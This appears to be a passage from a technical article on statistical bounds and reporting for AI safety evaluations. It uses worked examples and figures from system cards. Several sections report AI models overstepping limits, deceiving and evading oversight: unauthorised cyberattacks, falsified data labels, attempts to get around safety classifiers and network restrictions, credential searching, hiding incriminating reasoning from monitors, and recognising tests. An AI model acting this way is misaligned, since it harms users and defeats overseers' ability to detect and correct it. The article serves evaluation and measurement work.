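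A developer who distrusts trials in which the model recognised a test can leave them out. If the everyday stratum's 1,000 clean trials included 900 of these, the remaining 100 would give a bound of 3.0% instead of 0.30%. Leaving them out is safer than keeping all 1,000, provided the monitor catches most cases of recognition and the remaining 100 requests are still typical of everyday use. This approach doesn't work for a test that the model always recognises, because no trials remain.

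### Adding an allowance for shift

The developer can also widen the interval by an explicit allowance for shift, meaning differences between the test and real use. Changes in the shares of known strata are easier to handle because a range of permitted mixes can cover them. The allowance is for changes within strata, new kinds of request and differences in the model's behaviour.

One option is to assume that the real failure rate is at most k times the rate under test conditions. If U is the upper bound that allows for sampling error, the new bound is k × U. The factor must multiply the bound because an estimate of zero would stay zero when multiplied. With k = 2, the everyday bound rises from 0.30% to 0.60%.

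Another option is to assume that a share ε of real requests is of a kind missing from the test, and that the model fails on at most a share M of them. The bound is then

(1 − ε) × U + ε × M

The invented assistant's overall gamma bound was 0.44%. If 1% of requests are of a new kind and the developer assumes nothing about them, M is 100% and the bound rises to 1.4%. If the developer can argue that the new requests are no worse than adversarial ones, M is 10.3% and the bound is 0.54%. The lower bound depends on this argument about untested requests, which more trials of the old kinds can't settle.

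### How far the allowance can be justified

Past forecasts offer some evidence about how large k should be. For five of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the real rate was more than double the forecast, and for three of those five it was more than triple. The two largest ratios of real rate to forecast were 21, for calculator hacking, and 3.5, for extremist content.

If a new forecast is equally likely to rank anywhere among these 20, it has a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of having the largest ratio and a 2 in 21 chance (9.5%) of having one of the two largest. A factor of 21 therefore gives 95% confidence, and a factor of 3.5 gives about 90%. For the sensitive stratum, whose sampling bound is 2.1%, these factors give bounds of 43% and 7.4%. After allowing for the 5% chance of error in the sampling bound, confidence is at least 90% for the 43% bound and at least 85% for the 7.4% bound.

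The size of the allowance depends almost entirely on whether the developer includes the forecast for calculator hacking. Without it, a factor of 3.5 would be enough for 95% confidence. The developer might leave it out because OpenAI says it has since fixed the suspected fault in the simulation. Keeping it seems wiser, though, because the allowance exists to cover unforeseen errors. Nobody knew about this error before the release, and the next simulation may have a different fault.

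The assumption behind these percentages is also doubtful, because all 20 forecasts concern one model from one company and share the same simulation. They are therefore much weaker evidence than forecasts for 20 separate releases would be. The forecasts also include sampling error, which the bound already covers, so the factors may be somewhat too large for this purpose.

The factors give little information about tests that don't use real conversations. On OpenAI's challenging prompts, GPT-5.4 produced harassment 21% of the time, about 330 times its rate in real use. A handwritten test might underestimate the rate by as much if the model recognises the test or the test omits the requests that cause failures. Without past comparisons of similar tests with later use, a developer who picks k = 2 or k = 5 is relying on judgement, and the resulting bound no longer has a stated confidence level.

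After release, the developer can replace much of this judgement with measurement by grading a random sample of real conversations. The developer then doesn't have to adjust the resulting bound for differences between test and use, but must still correct it for the grader's errors. The bound applies only to the period the conversations came from.

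## Combining and presenting intervals in a safety report

A safety report usually covers several tests of different harms, run by different evaluators on a model that may have a filter in front of it. Readers want a few overall figures, so the writers have to combine the separate intervals without losing their guarantees.

### Results from several evaluators

If two evaluators estimate the same target rate, the developer can add their counts. Suppose an outside laboratory draws its own 500 adversarial requests from the same source as the developer, tests the same version of the invented assistant, applies the same policy and finds 44 failures. The two tests together have 84 failures in 1,000 trials. The combined Wilson interval is 6.8%–10.3%, narrower than the 5.9%–10.7% from the developer's test alone.

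Outside evaluators rarely estimate the same rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation and counted how often it took malicious actions against outside targets. Astra took such actions in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task.

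Adding these counts gives 79 failures in 10,999 runs, or 0.72%. This figure isn't the failure rate in any real situation, and it is low mainly because Apollo ran so many trials. Even AISI's two rates, 12% and 0.4%, shouldn't be combined, because changing the instructions made a thirtyfold difference with the same evaluator and model.

Often the evaluators study the same kind of failure but write their own requests and use their own graders. A random-effects model suits this case because it assumes that each evaluator is measuring a somewhat different true rate, and it estimates how much these rates vary. Suppose five evaluators each run 500 adversarial trials on the assistant and see 20, 30, 40, 55 and 65 failures, so their observed rates run from 4% to 13%. Adding the counts would give a pooled rate of 8.4%, with an interval from 7.4% to 9.6% that excludes four of the five observed rates.

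A simple version of the random-effects calculation works as follows:

1. Convert each rate to the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that the final interval can't go below zero. The average is −2.47, which corresponds to a rate of 7.8%.
2. Calculate the variance of the five logits, which is 0.262.
3. Subtract the variance that sampling error alone would produce. For x failures in n trials this is about 1/x + 1/(n − x), and it averages 0.031. The remaining 0.232 is the variance between evaluators.
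4. Divide 0.262 by 5 to get the variance of the average, 0.052.
5. For the true rate that a sixth evaluator would measure, add 0.232 and 0.052 and take the square root, which is 0.533. Multiply by 2.78, the 95% multiplier for five evaluators, and convert the ends back to rates.

Step 5 gives a prediction interval of 1.9% to 27%. The interval for the average rate across evaluators is narrower, from 4.3% to 13.7%. Readers who want to know what the next evaluator might find need the prediction interval. More trials per evaluator would hardly change this interval, because almost all the variance comes from differences between evaluators. The prediction interval also assumes that the sixth evaluator resembles the first five, so it doesn't apply to a much more skilled attacker.

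Measurement scientists use related models when laboratories disagree. According to the National Academies, a NIST statistician explained that in a Bayesian hierarchical model, wrong results have little effect on the final answer, while the intervals for the laboratories that produced them still include the correct value. The analysis doesn't have to exclude any laboratory, which avoids a political problem. Giving outliers little weight makes sense when every laboratory measures the same physical quantity, because an outlying result is then probably a mistake. But in safety testing, the evaluator who finds a 13% failure rate may be better at attacking the model. The report should therefore list each evaluator's result beside any average.

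To find out how much of their disagreement comes from grading, evaluators can all grade the same stored responses. A NIST guide to measurement uncertainty describes this kind of proficiency test as a "top-down" approach. The "bottom-up" alternative is an uncertainty budget, which lists each source of error and its size. A comparison between evaluators may reveal a source of error that a budget omits because nobody thought of it.

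### Several kinds of harm

A response can break a policy in more than one way. The chance that it contains at least one harm is at most the sum of the chances of each harm (the union bound). The sum is too high if some responses contain more than one harm.

If the developer adds upper bounds instead of known rates, each bound needs a Bonferroni correction so that all of them hold at once. Suppose the developer tests for three harms separately, each with 1,000 ordinary requests and no failures. Each corrected bound is 0.41%, so the bound on the rate of responses with at least one of the three harms is 1.2%. If graders had checked a single set of 1,000 responses for all three harms and found none, that bound would be 0.30%. It is better to check every response for every harm and count the responses with at least one harm.

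Rates can be added only if they refer to the same trials or the same population. OpenAI reports that 3.4% of Astra's outcomes were misaligned in a test of realistic office tasks without special instructions, but it gives a rate of 6.8% for unauthorised transactions alone. Every unauthorised transaction is a misaligned outcome, so the rate for unauthorised transactions could not be higher than the overall rate if both came from the same set of tasks. OpenAI must have calculated the category rates on different sets of tasks, and readers would need to know the sizes of those sets to combine the rates.

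In the same table, OpenAI reports a rate of 0.0% for several categories without the number of tasks, which readers need to calculate an upper bound. Zero failures in 50 tasks would give an upper bound of 5.8%, while zero in 1,000 would give 0.30%. Readers can sometimes work out a minimum number. With instructions to ask for confirmation before risky actions, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol circumvented restrictions in 0.2% of cases, and Astra in 0.0%. A rate that rounds to 0.2% requires at least 400 trials. If Astra attempted the same tasks, its upper bound is at most about 0.75%.

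The report should also give separate bounds for the most severe harms, even if the combined failure rate is small, because that rate counts every failure equally.

### A model behind a filter

Suppose the developer puts a filter in front of the invented assistant to block adversarial requests. The filter misses 5% of them, and the model fails on 8% of them. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.4% of adversarial requests get past the filter and make the model fail.

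That calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. Without this assumption, the joint failure rate could be as high as the smaller of the two rates, which is 5%. This would happen if every request that the filter missed also made the model fail. The exact formula is

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter misses, given that the model fails)

The last term may be much higher than the filter's average miss rate. A request disguised as a scene from a novel may fool both the model and the filter, particularly if the filter is a language model with similar training.

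The developer can measure this term by running the filter on the 40 requests that made the model fail. If it misses 10 of them, its miss rate on those requests is 25%. The joint failure rate is then 10/500 = 2%, with a one-sided upper bound of 3.4%. This 2% is five times the 0.4% obtained by multiplying the overall rates, but it is compatible with the filter's 5% average miss rate, which corresponds to 25 misses across all 500 adversarial requests.

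If the filter blocked all 40 failures, it could still miss up to 7.2% of the model's failures. The upper bound on the joint rate would be 0.60%, the zero-failure bound for 500 trials. A developer who wants a smaller upper bound would need to test the whole system on more adversarial requests.

The same problem affects filters that read responses instead of requests. A filter may catch 99% of a standard collection of harmful texts but do worse on the harmful texts this model writes, so the test should use this model's failures.

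OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards to measure its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. OpenAI says classifiers and other safeguards make harmful help much harder to obtain in practice. This is plausible, but readers can't calculate how much harder from the model's jailbreak rate and a classifier's average miss rate, because attackers will look for prompts that defeat both.

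### From a rate to expected incidents

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of trials in real use gives the expected number of incidents. The table does this for a million requests to the invented assistant, using one-sided 95% upper bounds.

| Stratum | Requests | Expected failures at the estimated rate | Expected failures at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 900,000 | 0 | 2,700 |
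| Sensitive | 90,000 | 900 | 1,900 |
| Adversarial | 10,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,700 | 4,400 |

The last row uses the gamma bound of 0.44%, so it is lower than the sum of the other rows. The everyday stratum has the lowest failure rate but could produce the most failures.

These are expected numbers, and the actual count would vary by chance. If failures are independent and 4,400 are expected, the standard deviation of the count is only about 66, so the uncertainty about the rate matters far more. For small volumes, the chance of at least one failure is more informative than the expected number. A user who sends 100 requests at a failure rate of 0.44% has a 36% chance of at least one failure.

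When a report multiplies a failure rate by a volume of use to estimate the number of failures, both must use the same unit. The Astra card reports a Gray Swan test of attacks hidden in web pages and documents, which estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. A million attempts make up about 67,000 series of 15, of which about 5,700 would include a success. Multiplying a million by 8.5% would wrongly give 85,000, because the 8.5% applies to each series rather than each attempt.

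### The two modes of Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 gives a combined interval that readers can check against its parts. Anthropic tested the model on requests that violated its policies, with and without "extended thinking", in which the model reasons for longer. The share of harmless responses was 98.45% (± 0.46%) in the standard mode and 99.06% (± 0.36%) with extended thinking. The overall share, 98.76% (± 0.29%), is the simple average of the two shares.

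If two estimates have half-widths a and b, and their errors have a correlation of r, the half-width of their average is

½ × √(a² + b² + 2 × r × a × b)

With r = 0, this gives ½ × √(0.46² + 0.36²) = 0.29, which matches Anthropic's figure. The same calculation for the previous model, Claude Opus 4, gives 0.43, which also matches. Anthropic therefore seems to have treated the two modes as independent.

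This would be right if each mode had received its own random sample of requests. If both modes received the same requests, an unusually hard request would probably lower both scores, and r would be positive. The results section of the card doesn't specify which was done. If the half-widths are 1.96 ordinary standard errors, there were about 2,770 trials in the standard mode and 2,760 with extended thinking. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4 gives about 2,750 and 2,790. These four nearly equal numbers suggest that Anthropic used a single set of requests, though it could also have drawn separate sets of the same size.

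If both modes were tested on the same requests, the correlation between their results could be at most about 0.78, because their failure rates differ. At that correlation, the overall half-width would be 0.39 percentage points instead of 0.29, and the upper end of the interval for the failure rate would rise from 1.53% to 1.63%. The correction is small here, but it would grow if the developer averaged ten modes or languages tested on the same requests.

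The card also doesn't define the ± beside these results. If it is one standard error rather than 1.96, the implied number of trials falls from about 2,770 to about 720, and the 95% intervals are almost twice as wide as the ranges shown.

With extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.1 wrongly refused 0.04% (± 0.10%) of harmless requests, a range that extends below zero. The ordinary formula can't produce this half-width from a count of refusals. With x refusals, it gives about 1.96 × rate / √x, which is at most 0.09 percentage points here if there was at least one refusal. Anthropic must have used a different formula or scoring method, and readers can't tell which. An interval with separate lower and upper limits, such as a Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval, would have avoided the impossible negative values.

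### Standard errors and overlapping intervals

Many developers plot one standard error on each side of an estimate, a range that contains the true value only about 68% of the time. Arawjo argues in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that readers treat such bars as nearly certain to contain the true value. He found that AI companies often don't label what their error bars represent. Anthropic, for example, labelled some benchmark results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without stating whether the bars showed standard errors or confidence intervals.

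Resampling within problems captures only how much the model's answers vary from run to run, so the error bars could be much too narrow for a claim about the wider population of problems.

For large samples with many failures, a reader can get a 95% interval by taking the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. When failures are rare, this method works as poorly as the Wald interval and gives the everyday stratum an interval of zero width.

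Comparing two models by whether their intervals overlap is also unreliable. Suppose two independent estimates have equal standard errors. If their 95% intervals just touch, the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is only √2 times as large as that of each estimate, so the p-value is about 0.006. The difference can be significant at the 5% level even if the intervals overlap by up to 29% of their width. With bars of one standard error, it is easy to mistake a nonsignificant difference for a significant one, because two bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of 0.16.

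The modes of Claude Opus 4.1 illustrate this. The failure rate was 1.55% in the standard mode and 0.94% with extended thinking, and the intervals overlap between 1.09% and 1.30%. The half-width of the difference is

√(a² + b² − 2 × r × a × b)

If the modes are independent, the difference is 0.61 ± 0.58 percentage points, which just excludes zero. If they share requests, r is positive, which makes the average less precise but the difference more precise, with a half-width as low as 0.29 points.

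Miller criticises the common practice of bolding the best score without necessarily testing whether the difference is significant. In its table of harmless requests, Anthropic bolds Claude Opus 4's overall refusal rate of 0.05% because it is lower than Claude Opus 4.1's 0.08%. The ± on each rate is larger than this difference of 0.03 percentage points, and Anthropic's text correctly describes the two models as comparable.

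For charts, Arawjo recommends 95% intervals with clear labels. He also suggests bars that fade towards the limits of the 99% and 99.9% intervals, because experiments by Correll and Gleicher found that readers of ordinary error bars treat every value as either inside or outside the interval. For a comparison, though, the report should just give the difference and its interval.

### Unwanted actions by Claude Opus 5

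Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes failures that its monitors caught while employees used the model. The model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. The card's summary puts these attempts at "fewer than 0.01%" of monitored completions, similar to the rate for Claude Mythos 5, but gives no count or interval beside this figure.

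Reporting the count would help because many results are compatible with "fewer than 0.01%". One unwanted action in 20,000 completions is a rate of 0.005%, with a one-sided upper bound of 0.024%. If there were 500 in 10 million, the rate would be the same but the bound would be 0.0054%. Without counts, readers also can't judge whether the two models' rates are comparable or merely both small.

The rate is per completion, but an agent may produce many completions during one task. If a task took 50 independent completions and each had a 0.01% chance of an unwanted action, about 0.5% of tasks would contain at least one such action. A manager who plans to delegate a thousand tasks to the model needs the rate per task.

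Anthropic also found that the safety instructions on its website improved the model's handling of harmful requests compared with direct developer access without them. Each setting has its own target rate, and a company building a product on the model should use the rate for the setting that matches its product.

### Astra's 54,218 coding tasks

OpenAI simulated Astra's behavior in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using tasks that its employees had previously given to Codex. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 conversations, with another language model imitating the responses of software tools. A monitor then rated the severity of each result from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

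OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the result as "roughly half as many flags" for Astra. The system card gives the counts, from which readers can calculate intervals. The table shows these intervals per 100,000 tasks, assuming the tasks are independent.

| Model and severity | Flagged tasks | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 3 or higher | 73 | 135 | 106 to 169 |
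| GPT-6 Astra, 3 or higher | 34 | 63 | 43 to 88 |
| Either model, 4 | 0 | 0 | up to 5.5 (one-sided) |

The reduction is 53%. If no task was flagged for both models, its 95% interval runs from about 30% to 69%. If all 34 of Astra's flagged tasks were also flagged for Sol, the interval is 40% to 64%. Either way, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. OpenAI gives the totals but not the number of tasks flagged for both models, which it could easily add.

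The bound of 5.5 per 100,000 comes from the 3/n rule. It is low enough to be useful, but if the true rate were that high, a million such tasks would include about 55 actions of the highest severity on average. A team that ran 1,000 tasks a month would have about a 48% chance of at least one such action within a year.

Dependence between tasks could raise the bound, because the same employee may give Codex many similar tasks in the same code repository. If, for example, the tasks came in equal numbers from 2,000 employees, a bound that allowed for any dependence between one employee's tasks would be 3/2,000, or 150 per 100,000. This figure is pessimistic, and the true dependence may be weak.

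A larger concern is that the monitor may have missed a greater share of Astra's severe actions than of Sol's. It judged misalignment from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Suppose the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe actions but only 60% of Astra's. The true counts would be about 81 and 57, a reduction of 30% instead of 53%. If the monitor caught Astra's severe actions less than 47% as often as Sol's, Astra would have the higher true rate. OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so the gap between the models may be much smaller in ordinary tasks. Estimating the monitor's sensitivity for each model would settle the question better than running more tasks.

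OpenAI checked whether the models behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. On tasks where neither model's reasoning showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at severity 3 than Sol, though the models may have suspected a test without saying so.

Although Astra drew fewer flags overall, it drew more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI recommends using these results mainly as evidence about internal use, since outside customers may give Codex different tasks.

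The card describes the limits of zero counts better than it quantifies them. In one test, Astra never attacked a deliberately vulnerable server that it had no permission to access, while Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI states that the zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, and it expanded its discussion of such limits six days after publishing the card. Readers would need the number of runs to calculate an upper bound on Astra's attack rate, even for this one test.

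### What NIST AI 800-2 asks for

In January 2026, NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide for people who evaluate language models, and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and limited to automated benchmarks. The guidance covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the centre responsible for the guidance has been renamed CAISSI.

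According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. Either measure of uncertainty is fine for a benchmark score of 80%, but if a safety test had no failures, an evaluator could follow this advice and report a misleading standard error of zero.

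Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives more detail. The draft lists two sources of variation, randomness in a model's responses and the choice of test items, and warns that the analysis may leave out others, such as prompt format. It also says evaluators should consider publishing results for each test item alongside the totals, and describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Item-level results would let readers calculate the correlation between two modes or two models, which they can't do from the totals in the Anthropic and OpenAI cards.

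The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and call for reports of worst cases and the severity of failures, because a few catastrophic failures can be harder to accept than many harmless ones. They also want each task run several times to show whether a model always fails on the same tasks or on different ones each time. A developer can fix or block failures on a known set of tasks, but not unpredictable failures.

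In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from ten members including the United States, Japan and the European Union, published guidance that builds on the NIST draft. *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to check automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It also asks them to record every change they make to a test while refining it, which would help readers spot repeated attempts to get a good result. But it does not cover the interpretation of results, tests in which people attack a model, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most of the failure rates in a safety report come from these two kinds of test, so a developer can follow both documents and still have no agreed format for reporting them.

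A Canadian government guide, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advises evaluators to share an evaluation's purpose, methods, system settings, uncertainty and limitations, but to withhold details that would enable misuse. A developer can keep prompts about pathogens private while publishing how many there were and how many led to failures.

### A reporting table for the invented assistant

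The table below has what a reader needs to check the invented assistant's results. We assume the developer planned the test in advance and picked Portuguese as a subgroup before seeing any results. The Portuguese figures come from the earlier example, with 200 of the 2,000 requests and five adversarial failures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target rate | Probability that a response to a randomly chosen future user request breaks the written policy |
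| System tested | One fixed version of the assistant, with the settings users get and no filter |
| Failures / trials | Everyday 0 / 1,000; sensitive 5 / 500; adversarial 40 / 500 |
| Weights | 90%, 9% and 1% of requests |
| Uncertainty in weights | Permitted ranges of 85–95%, 4–12% and 0.5–3% |
| Overall estimate | 0.17% |
| Overall upper bound | 0.44% for the stated weights; 0.64% for any permitted weights |
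| Upper bound for each stratum | Everyday 0.30%; sensitive 2.1%; adversarial 10.3% |
| Bounds if all three must hold at once | Everyday 0.41%; sensitive 2.5%; adversarial 11.0% |
| Method and level | Gamma for overall rates and Clopper-Pearson for strata; one-sided, 95% |
| Dependence | Each request used once and drawn independently; no correction |
| Looks at the data | One, after the planned 2,000 trials |
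| Grader error | Assumed to be zero; if the grader caught only half the failures in every stratum, the overall bound would be 0.88% |
| Difference between test and use | No allowance beyond the weights; if 1% of requests were of an untested kind, the overall bound would be 1.4% |
| Subgroup: Portuguese | Estimate 0.1%; upper bound 2.8%, assuming the same weights |
| Expected failures per million requests | 1,700; up to 4,400 at the overall upper bound |

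A summary could then read: "We estimate that the assistant breaks our policy on 0.17% of requests. With 95% confidence, the rate is at most 0.44%, if our graders are accurate and users send the mix of requests we expect. On adversarial requests, the rate is about 8% and could be as high as 10.3%."

The row for Portuguese shows why a report should give a bound beside every estimate. The estimated rate for Portuguese is lower than the overall rate, but its upper bound is more than six times as high. The test included only 100 everyday requests in Portuguese, and these represent 90% of what Portuguese speakers send. A report that gave only the estimates would suggest that the assistant is safer in Portuguese, when the developer has merely tested it less in that language.
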